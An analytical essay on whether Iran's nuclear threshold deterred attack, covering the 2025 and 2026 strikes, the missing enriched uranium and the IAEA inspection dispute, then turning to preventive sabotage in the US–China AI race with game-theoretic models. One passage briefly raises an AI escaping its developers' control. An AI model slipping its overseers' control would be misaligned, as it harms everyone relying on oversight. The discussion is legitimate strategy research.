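When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had spent about three years within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. Its experience can therefore show whether a threshold capability protects its owner. Israel's raids on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors could not, because they destroyed both reactors before either started up. Brewer's 2026 study focuses on October 2023 to January 2025, when Iran was in a long crisis with two stronger, nuclear-armed opponents and had strong reason to use whatever protection its programme offered.

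### The threshold as an asset

To deter attack, Iran relied on allied armed groups, missiles and drones, and its ability to build a nuclear bomb. The strongest of the armed groups was Hezbollah in Lebanon. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel invaded Gaza, Iran's leaders wanted the war to harm Israel and the United States without spreading to Iran. By early February 2024, groups they backed had attacked American forces more than 170 times. The United States first responded after 19 attacks in ten days, and its early responses hit mainly minor targets.

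From late 2023, Iran made its nuclear capability more visible. In November, just after the IAEA's board met without censuring it, Iran sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It also resumed connecting its IR-6 centrifuges in a way that makes weapons-grade enrichment easier. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a weapon. The following month his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

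Brewer thinks this worked for a while against the United States. Washington chose not to seek a formal censure of Iran in November 2023 or March 2024, and talked its European allies out of it, because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its programme. But the Biden administration also wanted to keep the Gaza war from spreading, so it might have held back even if Iran had had no enrichment programme. That restraint ended in late January 2024, when a militia attack killed three American soldiers. American forces struck 85 targets in reply, and Iran made its allies in Iraq and Syria stop their attacks. Around the same time, Iran diluted a little of its 60 per cent enriched uranium for the first time, after Western governments had warned it privately about the growing stockpile.

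Iran's threats became explicit in April 2024. Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria on 1 April, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel on 13 April. Iran then closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because it expected Israel to bomb them. This precaution was dangerous because a state starting a dash for a bomb would also shut inspectors out.

While Iran waited for Israel's answer, the Revolutionary Guards commander in charge of protecting the nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Until then, officials had usually denied any interest in a bomb and cited a religious decree against nuclear weapons issued by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In May his adviser Kamal Kharrazi said that if someone threatened Iran's existence, there would be "no choice but to change our military doctrine". Fuhrmann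 calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation.

Israel responded on 19 April with a small strike that destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site, and said little about it in public. Iranian leaders may have concluded that their threats had worked.

### The threshold as a liability

The April exchange also showed how weak Iran's missile force was. Many of the missiles failed to launch, and Israel, the United States and their Arab partners intercepted most of the rest. Over the next eight months Iran lost much of what it had relied on to protect the nuclear programme. Israel killed Hezbollah's leadership in September and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed the last of Iran's S-300s, its best air-defence systems, along with twelve mixers needed to make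 solid missile fuel. The Assad government in Syria, Iran's only allied state, fell in December.

Iran now depended more on its nuclear capability, and Israeli aircraft could reach it more easily. Iran's leaders mostly did not repeat their nuclear threats in October, even though an attack on the programme looked more likely than it had in April, which suggests that they no longer believed in those threats. A journalist asked Eslami whether Iran might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. He replied that parliament would have to decide first, the Guardian Council would have to approve, and 90 days of negotiations would follow. Only 39 of the 290 members of parliament signed a call for a new defence doctrine.

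Brewer infers that Tehran had come to see nuclear threats as an invitation to attack. He is probably right, but Iran had a new, more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, who might have toned down the threats anyway. Public statements are also weak evidence of what Khamenei thought.

Iran moved closer to a bomb in secret. Alongside the computer modelling and explosives work that American and Israeli intelligence detected in 2024, it did research on metals. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to build a crude device, presumably because that would be faster. American officials did not regard the earlier work as a renewed weapons programme, and had no evidence that Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Iran's leaders may have seen such work as insurance, but Israel took it to mean that Iran was shortening the one step that still took months.

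### What happens to the theory

Iran looks like a good test of latent deterrence. Brewer judges that it met Fuhrmann's three conditions: it could make fissile material and its rivals knew it, the stakes were very high, and its programme was not clearly aimed at building a weapon. Israel attacked anyway, so on this reading the theory failed.

Iran probably did not meet Fuhrmann's condition of restraint, which includes avoiding work on explosives. Iran's rivals knew it was doing such work, so Fuhrmann could argue that Iran lost its protection as his theory predicts.

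That answer preserves the theory but makes it less useful to a state in trouble. Governments that fear attack need latent deterrence most, but they also have the strongest reason to start preparing a weapon in case deterrence fails. If quiet preparation is enough to forfeit the protection, few governments will keep it through a serious crisis. Brewer writes that, at Iran's level of latency, the remaining ambiguity about weaponisation could look to its rivals like "a distinction without a difference". Volpe's argument also fits Iran, which could easily persuade others that it was able to build a bomb but was too close to one for its promises of restraint to reassure them.

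Israel had reasons to doubt Iran's threat to build a bomb if attacked. Iranian officials had been inconsistent about what would make them build one. One mentioned any attack on Iranian soil, another a threat to the nuclear sites, and others a threat to the Islamic Republic's existence. By early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all of these lines, though not the last, and Iran had not built a bomb. Israel's intelligence on Iran was also good enough that its leaders expected to learn of a dash for a bomb in time to stop it. If they were right, attacking made an Iranian bomb less likely, and the threat to build one in response carried little weight.

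Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. That is true of the period, but Iran's conventional defences were collapsing at the same time. Hezbollah's defeat and the loss of the S-300s would have made Iran less safe even without a nuclear programme. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants while those defences were intact, even though Iran was already within days of having the material for a bomb. The case is stronger evidence that latency cannot replace conventional defences than that latency is dangerous by itself.

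### Why June 2025

Israel considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024 but chose other targets. It bombed the nuclear sites eight months later, though estimates of Iran's breakout time had hardly changed.

| | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, on American estimates | A week or two | Probably less than a week |
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | Less than 275 kg | 440.9 kg |
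| Weaponisation work | Modelling, explosives and metals | Also ways of building a crude device |
| Air defences | Some S-300s left | No S-300s left |
| Allies | Hezbollah crippled | Hezbollah crippled and Assad gone |
| American position | Urged Israel to spare nuclear sites | Willing to let Israel attack |

Iran's uranium stockpile had grown a lot, but it was enough for several bombs on both dates. The weaponisation work mattered more because it now accounted for almost all of the time Iran would need to finish a bomb.

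Israel and the United States disagreed about how far that work had got. Lillis and Cohen report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, asked about the difference, said the intelligence was "absolutely clear" about a secret plan to turn the uranium into a weapon. Davenport (2025) notes in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* that neither government presented intelligence showing that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

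US officials also disagreed with each other. US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, thought Iran could get a usable weapon sooner than the civilian agencies estimated. A senior official told CNN that Iran was "about as close as you can get before building" a weapon, according to a version of the story on KEYT's website. President Trump dismissed the civilian assessment, saying "I don't care" and that Iran had been "very close", according to Ynet's *US intel challenges Israeli position on Iran*.

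Netanyahu defended the attack by saying of the bomb, "It could be a year. It could be within a few months." That timeline was less urgent than his talk of a secret plan suggests, and it was close to the American estimate of three to six months to produce the material and build the device. The two governments disagreed more about whether Iran was trying to build a bomb than about how soon it could have one.

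Brewer lists other motives. Israel accepted more risk after October 2023, feared that Iran was about to start mass-producing ballistic missiles, and had less reason to fear retaliation. He thinks the Trump administration's consent was probably crucial, because in 2024 Israel had held back mainly to avoid a rupture with Washington.

American help also mattered because Israel had no bomb that could destroy the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Brett McGurk, a former American diplomat, warned a few days into the war that if Fordow survived, "you could actually have a worse problem", because Iran would still have the plant and more reason to build a weapon. Davenport infers that Netanyahu meant to draw the United States in.

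Israel started bombing on 13 June, but Fordow, Iran's best-protected enrichment plant, was still intact when the United States hit it on 22 June. On some estimates, Fordow needed less than a week to make the material for a bomb, so this was a strange way to begin if breakout time was Israel's main worry. Iran does not seem to have tried to make the material during those nine days of heavy attack. Trying would probably have brought the United States in sooner, and Iran would still have had to turn the material into a weapon. The episode suggests that a breakout time of days is much less useful in a war than it sounds.

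Breakout time explains why Israel regarded Iran as a target and why it took the weaponisation work so seriously. It explains little about the date of the attack, because Iran had been able to make enough material for a bomb in under a week since November 2022, 31 months earlier. Iran's weakness and Washington's consent explain the date better. The models allow for this. In the earlier worked example, halving the attacker's cost of war also halved the highest chance of a bomb in the coming round that it would tolerate, from 22 to 11 per cent. A programme with a steady 15 per cent chance would therefore be safe until the collapse of its defences halved that cost, and would then become a target even though it had not advanced.

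Israel did have only a limited time to attack with few losses, because Iran could replace its air defences and rebuild its missile factories. This resembles the closing window in the theory of preventive war, but rebuilding Iran's conventional forces would have closed the window even if the nuclear programme had not advanced.

### What the bombing changed

Israel first attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz, military commanders and missile sites, among other targets. It also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and the complex at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into other forms and stored some of its most highly enriched stock.

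Estimates of the damage varied as widely as the earlier estimates of the threat. According to Davenport, the Defense Intelligence Agency first thought the American strikes had set Iran back by "maybe a few months", while the Pentagon said one to two years and Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". Grossi thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Some of these estimates measured different kinds of recovery. A state can start a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds three large plants, and those few may be enough for a bomb.

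The most useful comparison comes from American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to make both the material and a bomb. Reuters described these estimates in May 2026, in a report that The Straits Times published as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026).

| | Just before June 2025 | After June 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
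| American estimate of time to a bomb | 3–6 months | 9–12 months | 9–12 months |
| Enrichment plants known to be working | Three | None | None |
| 60 per cent uranium | 440.9 kg, under inspection | Mostly intact, whereabouts unverified | Mostly intact, whereabouts unverified |
| Inspectors at the enrichment plants | Yes | No | No |

The midpoint of the estimate rose by six months. The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. If Iran had started straight after the June 2025 strikes, and the estimate was right, it would have finished between about March and June 2026. The estimate was unchanged in May, which suggests American analysts had seen no sign that Iran had started. No one has shown that the strikes delayed a bomb Iran was already building, but they gave other governments more time to respond if it ever began.

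### A second war on a longer clock

Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Their first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil.

This war is hard to explain if short breakout times drive attacks. Iran was further from a bomb than in June 2025 and had no enrichment plant known to be working, yet the second attack was much larger than the first. Brewer attributes the second attack to Iran's weakness, widespread protests in early 2026 and concern that Iran was rebuilding its forces. He describes the aim as toppling the government and destroying its conventional military power.

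American officials still gave the bomb as their reason. Vice-President J.D. Vance wrote on 2 March that stopping Iran from ever getting one was "the goal of this operation". Both accounts could be true if Washington had stopped trying to lengthen Iran's timeline and instead wanted to remove the government that might use it. Leaders may also have distrusted the estimate of nine to twelve months, because inspectors had by then been unable to check the uranium for eight months.

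The war left the estimate unchanged because American forces mostly bombed conventional targets. Israel did hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant, but few remained that aircraft could destroy. Brewer told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that when the first attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. The agency thinks roughly half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it cannot check.

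Because of this stock, destroying three enrichment plants gained only months. By the earlier arithmetic, one ordinary cascade of about 170 IR-6 centrifuges could make enough weapons-grade uranium from it for a bomb in about eighteen days, or perhaps five to eight weeks allowing for the inefficiency of real plants. Iran would need only a room, a power supply and a small fraction of the centrifuges it once had, rather than another plant like Natanz.

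Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued in June 2025 that it hardly mattered where the uranium was, because the strikes had destroyed the plant at Isfahan that turned it into metal. Iran needs uranium metal to make a bomb, but a workshop that handles enough of it for a few weapons is probably easier to rebuild and hide than an enrichment plant, so this obstacle may not last.

Washington came to treat Iran's enriched uranium as the main problem. In April 2026, Netanyahu said Vance had told him that its removal was the "central issue" for the United States, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). American officials considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to seize it, but they also tried to get it by agreement. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. Netanyahu's office said Trump had promised that a final deal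 would include removing the material from Iran, as Space War's *Trump vows US-Iran deal to include enriched material removal* reports.

The memorandum soon broke down, and the two sides went back to exchanging fire. Bombing could not reach the uranium and was not persuading Iran to hand it over. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an American assessment from July that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's terms.

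### Shutting out the inspectors

During the June 2025 war, Iran's parliament passed a law that barred cooperation with the IAEA until Iran had assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. After an agreement in Cairo that September, Iran let inspectors back into almost all the facilities that the strikes had missed, Grossi told the agency's board (IMNA, *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*), but it never let them into the bombed ones.

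The agency's June 2026 reports differed very little from those it issued just before the February war, according to The Korea Times (2026). The agency could add almost nothing about what the war had done to the uranium.

The plant that most worries inspectors is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning and they have never seen it. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and called itself "increasingly concerned", according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where much of the 60 per cent uranium may also be. The plant could be an empty hall, but if it has working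 centrifuges, Iran may have both the centrifuges and the uranium it needs for a covert breakout in the same mountain.

In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites. In November, he told the board that he could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports all three statements. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

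### The argument inside Iran

Iranian politicians have also argued about leaving the NPT. In June 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman said parliament had drafted a bill to withdraw. Parliament instead passed the law against cooperating with the IAEA, and Iran has stayed in the treaty.

Staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has advantages for a state that wants to keep its options open. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, which would warn Israel and the United States and perhaps justify another attack. By remaining a member but refusing inspectors access, Iran gets much of the secrecy of withdrawal without giving notice. The IAEA insists that Iran has no right to suspend inspections while it belongs to the treaty, but it cannot force Iran to admit inspectors.

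Iran's debate about building a bomb is harder to follow than its debate about the treaty. In January 2025 American intelligence agencies thought pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003, and that more open discussion had emboldened those who wanted a bomb. He died without ordering the restart. His decree against nuclear weapons had been the official reason for Iran's restraint, and American judgements of Iran's intentions had depended heavily on whether he had changed his mind. His death removed a leader who had held back for more than twenty years, and it made any future decision to build a bomb harder for outsiders to recognise.

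### The argument about a third attack

By late November 2026 Netanyahu was asking Washington to support another strike. AsiaOne's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a regional security official saying Israel had been "a step away" from attacking. Israel would have bombed alone but wanted American help against Iranian retaliation, and the administration resisted. Netanyahu's office called the story "total fake news", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. A senior American official warned that a strike without approval would end Netanyahu's relationship with Trump.

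Trump objected to the timing of new Israeli strikes more than to the strikes themselves. Netanyahu had lost his parliamentary majority in October and was staying on as caretaker while his rivals tried to form a government. Trump said on 29 November that Israel should first settle who was in charge. On 4 December he said that new strikes "would certainly make sense" once it had, though he planned to wait until the new year to decide his own next steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*.

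Breakout time hardly features in these accounts. Netanyahu's recent lobbying relied on intelligence about Iranian chemical weapons, and Trump doubted that the danger was immediate. Gadi Eisenkot, the former military chief who was trying to replace Netanyahu, said on 23 November that he saw no direct and immediate threat requiring action before a new government took office.

The deadlines were political. World Israel News' *Trump will ‘end’ relationship with Netanyahu if Israel strikes Iran unilaterally* (2026) reports that Netanyahu feared losing the chance of American action because the Democrats had won the congressional elections and would take control in January. Netanyahu's opponents pointed out that a new war could also help him form an emergency government and keep his job. Both motives could be real. An attacker can feel that time is running out for reasons unrelated to its target's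 actions, and a leader who wants a war for other reasons can still describe it as a last chance.

### Time bought or knowledge lost

Defenders of the strikes can point out that Iran had three working enrichment plants and now has none that anyone knows of, and that the estimated time to a bomb roughly doubled. The killing of scientists may have added more time than the estimate shows. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that although nobody can bomb knowledge, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Rubio argues that the loss of air defences leaves Iran less able to protect a future dash for a bomb. On this view, Israel and the United States can watch for rebuilding and bomb again if they see it. Grossi had seen no rebuilding 16 months after the first attack.

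Critics answer that the strikes ended the monitoring. Before June 2025, the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was the best measured part of Iran's programme, and now nobody outside Iran can verify where it is. Iran also learned that being close to a bomb did not protect it. It had refrained from building one, and its enemies attacked it twice, both times while it was negotiating with the United States. A government that drew that lesson would build its next programme in secret and try to finish a bomb.

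The two sides disagree partly about how much time would be left to stop a bomb once others noticed that Iran had started building one, which could in principle be estimated. Suppose that before June 2025 Iran needed four and a half months to build a bomb and outsiders would have taken two weeks to notice, leaving them four months to stop it. If Iran now needs ten and a half months, outsiders have more time than before only if they would notice in less than six and a half.

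Israel's record of penetrating Iran suggests that it would probably detect a secret attempt to build a bomb. It detected the weaponisation research in 2024 without help from inspectors, and it knew where to find the scientists. But inspectors had been the main check on the uranium, and one hidden cascade could now finish enriching it. The lack of visible rebuilding is only mildly reassuring. Iraq left the ruins of Osirak alone and enriched uranium elsewhere, and inspectors missed it for most of a decade.

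It is also misleading to call the strikes repeatable without considering the consequences. Israel and the United States can certainly bomb Iran again, but they can no longer count on a short war. The June 2025 war lasted twelve days. The one that began in February 2026 was still going on in December, after raising fuel prices around the world and contributing to the president's party losing control of Congress. Brewer observes that Iran held back when it thought its enemies' aims were limited and stopped holding back when it was fighting for survival.

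The bombing seems to have gained time that would have been useful if governments had used it to get the uranium out of Iran or the inspectors back in. They have done neither, and the attacks made both harder. Iran wants a guarantee against another war before it lets anyone see the material. Israel and the United States would struggle to make such a promise believable, because inspectors who found the uranium would also be showing them what to bomb. The commitment problem here lies with the stronger side rather than the rising one.

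## Advanced AI: would a state attack to stop a rival's lead?

The race to build advanced AI may tempt states to attack for the same reason that nuclear programmes do. The main rivals are the United States and China. Either could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people in nearly every field, could follow quickly if AI took over AI research, because each generation of systems would help to build a better one. During this "intelligence explosion", a lead of a few months might grow into a military advantage that no rival could match.

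A rival that expected this would think it was running out of time to stop the leader. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case in which the United States leads. China might not notice a very fast intelligence explosion in time, and a very slow one might never put the United States far enough ahead to threaten China. Progress over months or years would be more dangerous, because China would have both a reason to attack and time to do so.

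### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage (summarised in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, 2025). They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

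The rivals could start with cyberattacks and other sabotage that they could deny. If these failed, they could openly strike data centres and their power supplies. Delaney treats nuclear weapons as the most extreme step in this escalation. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so such buildings are already military targets. But that war had begun for other reasons, so the bombing is not evidence that a state would start a war over AI.

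MAIM is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should keep each other in check like this while AI develops slowly. Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

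He gives the first step a probability of about 70 per cent, the second about 60 per cent if the first holds, and the third about 60 per cent if both hold. Together, these give MAIM roughly a 25 per cent chance of being correct as a prediction. The chance of the first two steps alone, in which China attacks and causes a serious delay, is about 42 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. At 50 per cent for each step, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent.

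### Which beliefs raise the risk

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three ways in which AGI might lead to preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. Delaney's estimate is higher, but the two are compatible because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, most of which would fall well short of war.

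Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of their study:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different forms of preventive action would work
- what each form would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

In the formal models of nuclear breakout, the first three variables also determine whether a state attacks. The fourth covers both a later war and excessive demands from a stronger rival. In the commitment problem, the declining state fears those demands.

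The risk of an attack is greater when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and greater still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that falls behind may think it has time to catch up.

Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, thinks persuading leaders that AI will transform the world could make them more willing to go to war over it. But keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because leaders who grasped the stakes only during an intelligence explosion would have to decide in a hurry.

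RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes a paper arguing that uncertainty about AGI might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, or discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This finding fits the nuclear record better than MAIM does. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they attacked the programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran, and nobody attacked the American programme before 1945 to stop the first bomb. A state that had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have better means of attack, while a state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

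### Could an attack stop an AI project?

Several critics doubt that MAIM could deter anyone. Delaney draws on responses by researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and his own think tank, IAPS. MIRI published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, whose subtitle refers to the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Abecassis, Hendrycks and the RAND critics for differing views on whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme.

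An attacker would struggle to know when to act because an AI project, unlike a nuclear strike, has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable to a rival. Even the automation of AI research could happen gradually. The United States could add computing power in small steps, none large enough to provoke an attack.

Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also make its limits clearer by starting with minor sabotage. This is a good reply about deterrence, but an attacker would still not know which month was its last chance to strike. China might miss that chance if it waited for an unmistakable sign, and it would attack far too early if it treated every new data centre as a threat.

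The effects of an attack are also uncertain. A strike could destroy computers, but the developer might have copied the trained model to another site, just as Iran could move its uranium before it was bombed. The June 2025 strikes added about six months to the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, and six months is Delaney's minimum delay for a serious attack. A delay would help China only if China used the time to catch up or negotiate. Sabotage could have a more lasting effect if it left American officials unable to trust their own models for military work.

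The United States could make an AI project harder to stop by training models across many sites or putting data centres underground. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make a preventive attack less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient rather than concentrate on winning the race.

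Delaney points out that computing is still very centralised and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. During that work, China could see its chance to attack disappearing. Dispersal would create the same kind of deadline as Ehud Barak's "zone of immunity" in Iran, since an attack that was possible this year might be useless in three years. So dispersal may make attacks less likely in the long run but more tempting before it is complete.

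Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should instead favour data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity weak enough for rivals to see what was going on. Weak security might reassure China, but it would also make the models easier to steal, including by governments and groups with no interest in a stable balance.

### Would the winner dominate?

The case for attacking an AI project depends on the leader gaining an advantage that its rivals could not survive. James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would give the leader such an advantage. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

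Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Either would be enormously complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction and undermine trust within societies.

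Rendall and colleagues reply that people are poor judges of what a superintelligence could do, and that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Both points are fair, but they do not show that a disarming strike would work. A leader considering one would still have to risk their country's cities on an untested plan.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical truth. If Chinese leaders came to fear that American AI could soon disarm them, they might attack even though Fearon was right. This reply is strong, since a false belief helped start the 2003 Iraq war. But Fearon's argument could influence what leaders believe, especially if their own nuclear commanders agreed with him.

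A technological lead might not last, because China could steal American models or copy their methods. Delaney notes, however, that China has fewer chips to run them on. If China expected to catch up within a year or two, it would have much less reason to attack. The rivalry might then look more like the economic one between the United States and Japan in the 1980s.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of losing could make states deploy AGI before they know it is safe. "Preemption" in the title means deploying AGI before the rival does, not attacking the rival. Tan compares this race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

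$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-p)D}{p}$$

Here *V\** is the smallest prize that would justify striking, *I* is the upfront loss from striking first, *D* is the loss from nuclear war, and *p* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. Waiting is worth zero, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, the prize must exceed 12 if the strike has an even chance of success. The threshold falls to about 2.2 if the chance is 90 per cent and rises to 100 if it is 10 per cent. A more destructive war also raises the threshold. If *D* doubles to 20, a state with an even chance of success needs a prize of more than 22.

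In the AI race, *V* is the economic value of AGI, *I* is the investment needed to deploy it, and *p* is the chance that it does what its developers intend. If it does not, everyone suffers a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing if the technology works, so the payoffs are

$$\text{Leader} = pV - (1-p)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Loser} = -(1-p)D$$

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares winning with losing. The state deploys first if *pV* is greater than *I*. With an even chance of success, it deploys first if *V* is more than twice *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

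Suppose the prize is worth 6. Deploying first gives a state 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and letting its rival deploy first gives it −5. It therefore deploys, although both sides would be better off with no AGI, which would give each of them zero. Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 2 to 12. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 22, so a worse catastrophe makes self-destructive racing possible over a wider range of prizes.

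Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect similar reasoning from officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

Much of the contrast with nuclear weapons comes from Tan's assumptions about waiting. In the nuclear standoff, a state that waits keeps the peace, but in the AI race, its rival deploys anyway. If waiting kept the status quo in the AI race too, the threshold would be 12, the same as in the nuclear case. Waiting would also offer little safety in a nuclear standoff if each side were certain that the other was about to strike. Tan's result therefore depends on nobody expecting the race to stop, rather than on anything specific to AI.

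If the loser gets a share *S* of the prize, the threshold for deploying first becomes *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*). This table uses *I* = 1, *D* = 10 and an even chance that the AGI works as intended.

| Loser's share of the prize | A state deploys first if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth the risk if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| About 45% | 22 | 22 |
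| 50% | Never | 24 |

The suicide region disappears only once the loser's share reaches about 45 per cent, so doubts about total dominance weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Tan suggests closing the gap with an agreement to share the gains from AGI, but a winner that had become far stronger might not honour it.

Tan's equations leave out the loss of sovereignty that his text stresses. In them, a loser with no share of the prize gets a payoff of zero if the AGI works, the same as if nobody had built it. If being dominated would be worse for the loser than nobody building AGI, the pressure to deploy first would be even stronger. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons may therefore matter more for how much the loser suffers than for how much of the prize it gets.

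The risk of catastrophe also stops cancelling out if a state thinks one side's AGI is safer than the other's. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 60 per cent chance of working as intended and its rival's 50 per cent. With the same costs, it should deploy first if the prize is worth anything, mainly to keep the rival from doing so. But if it thinks the rival's AGI is safer, the risk gives it a reason to hold back.

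Neither side can attack in this model, but adding that option makes the catastrophe matter again. With a prize of 6, deploying first is worth −3. A state that could permanently stop its rival's project, and hold back its own, would do better as long as it lost less than 3 by attacking. If *D* doubles, that limit rises to 8. A state might therefore attack a rival's AI project even if it trusted the rival's intentions, because it feared that the AI would escape the rival's control.

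### When self-interest favours restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result because a state that pauses can still win. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. If the states are equally capable and only one pauses, it still wins between 18 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on how uncertain the technology is.

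The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. A cost of 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if a catastrophe costs | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Low | Less than 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | More than 8.9 |
| Total | Moderate | Less than 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | More than 2.2 |
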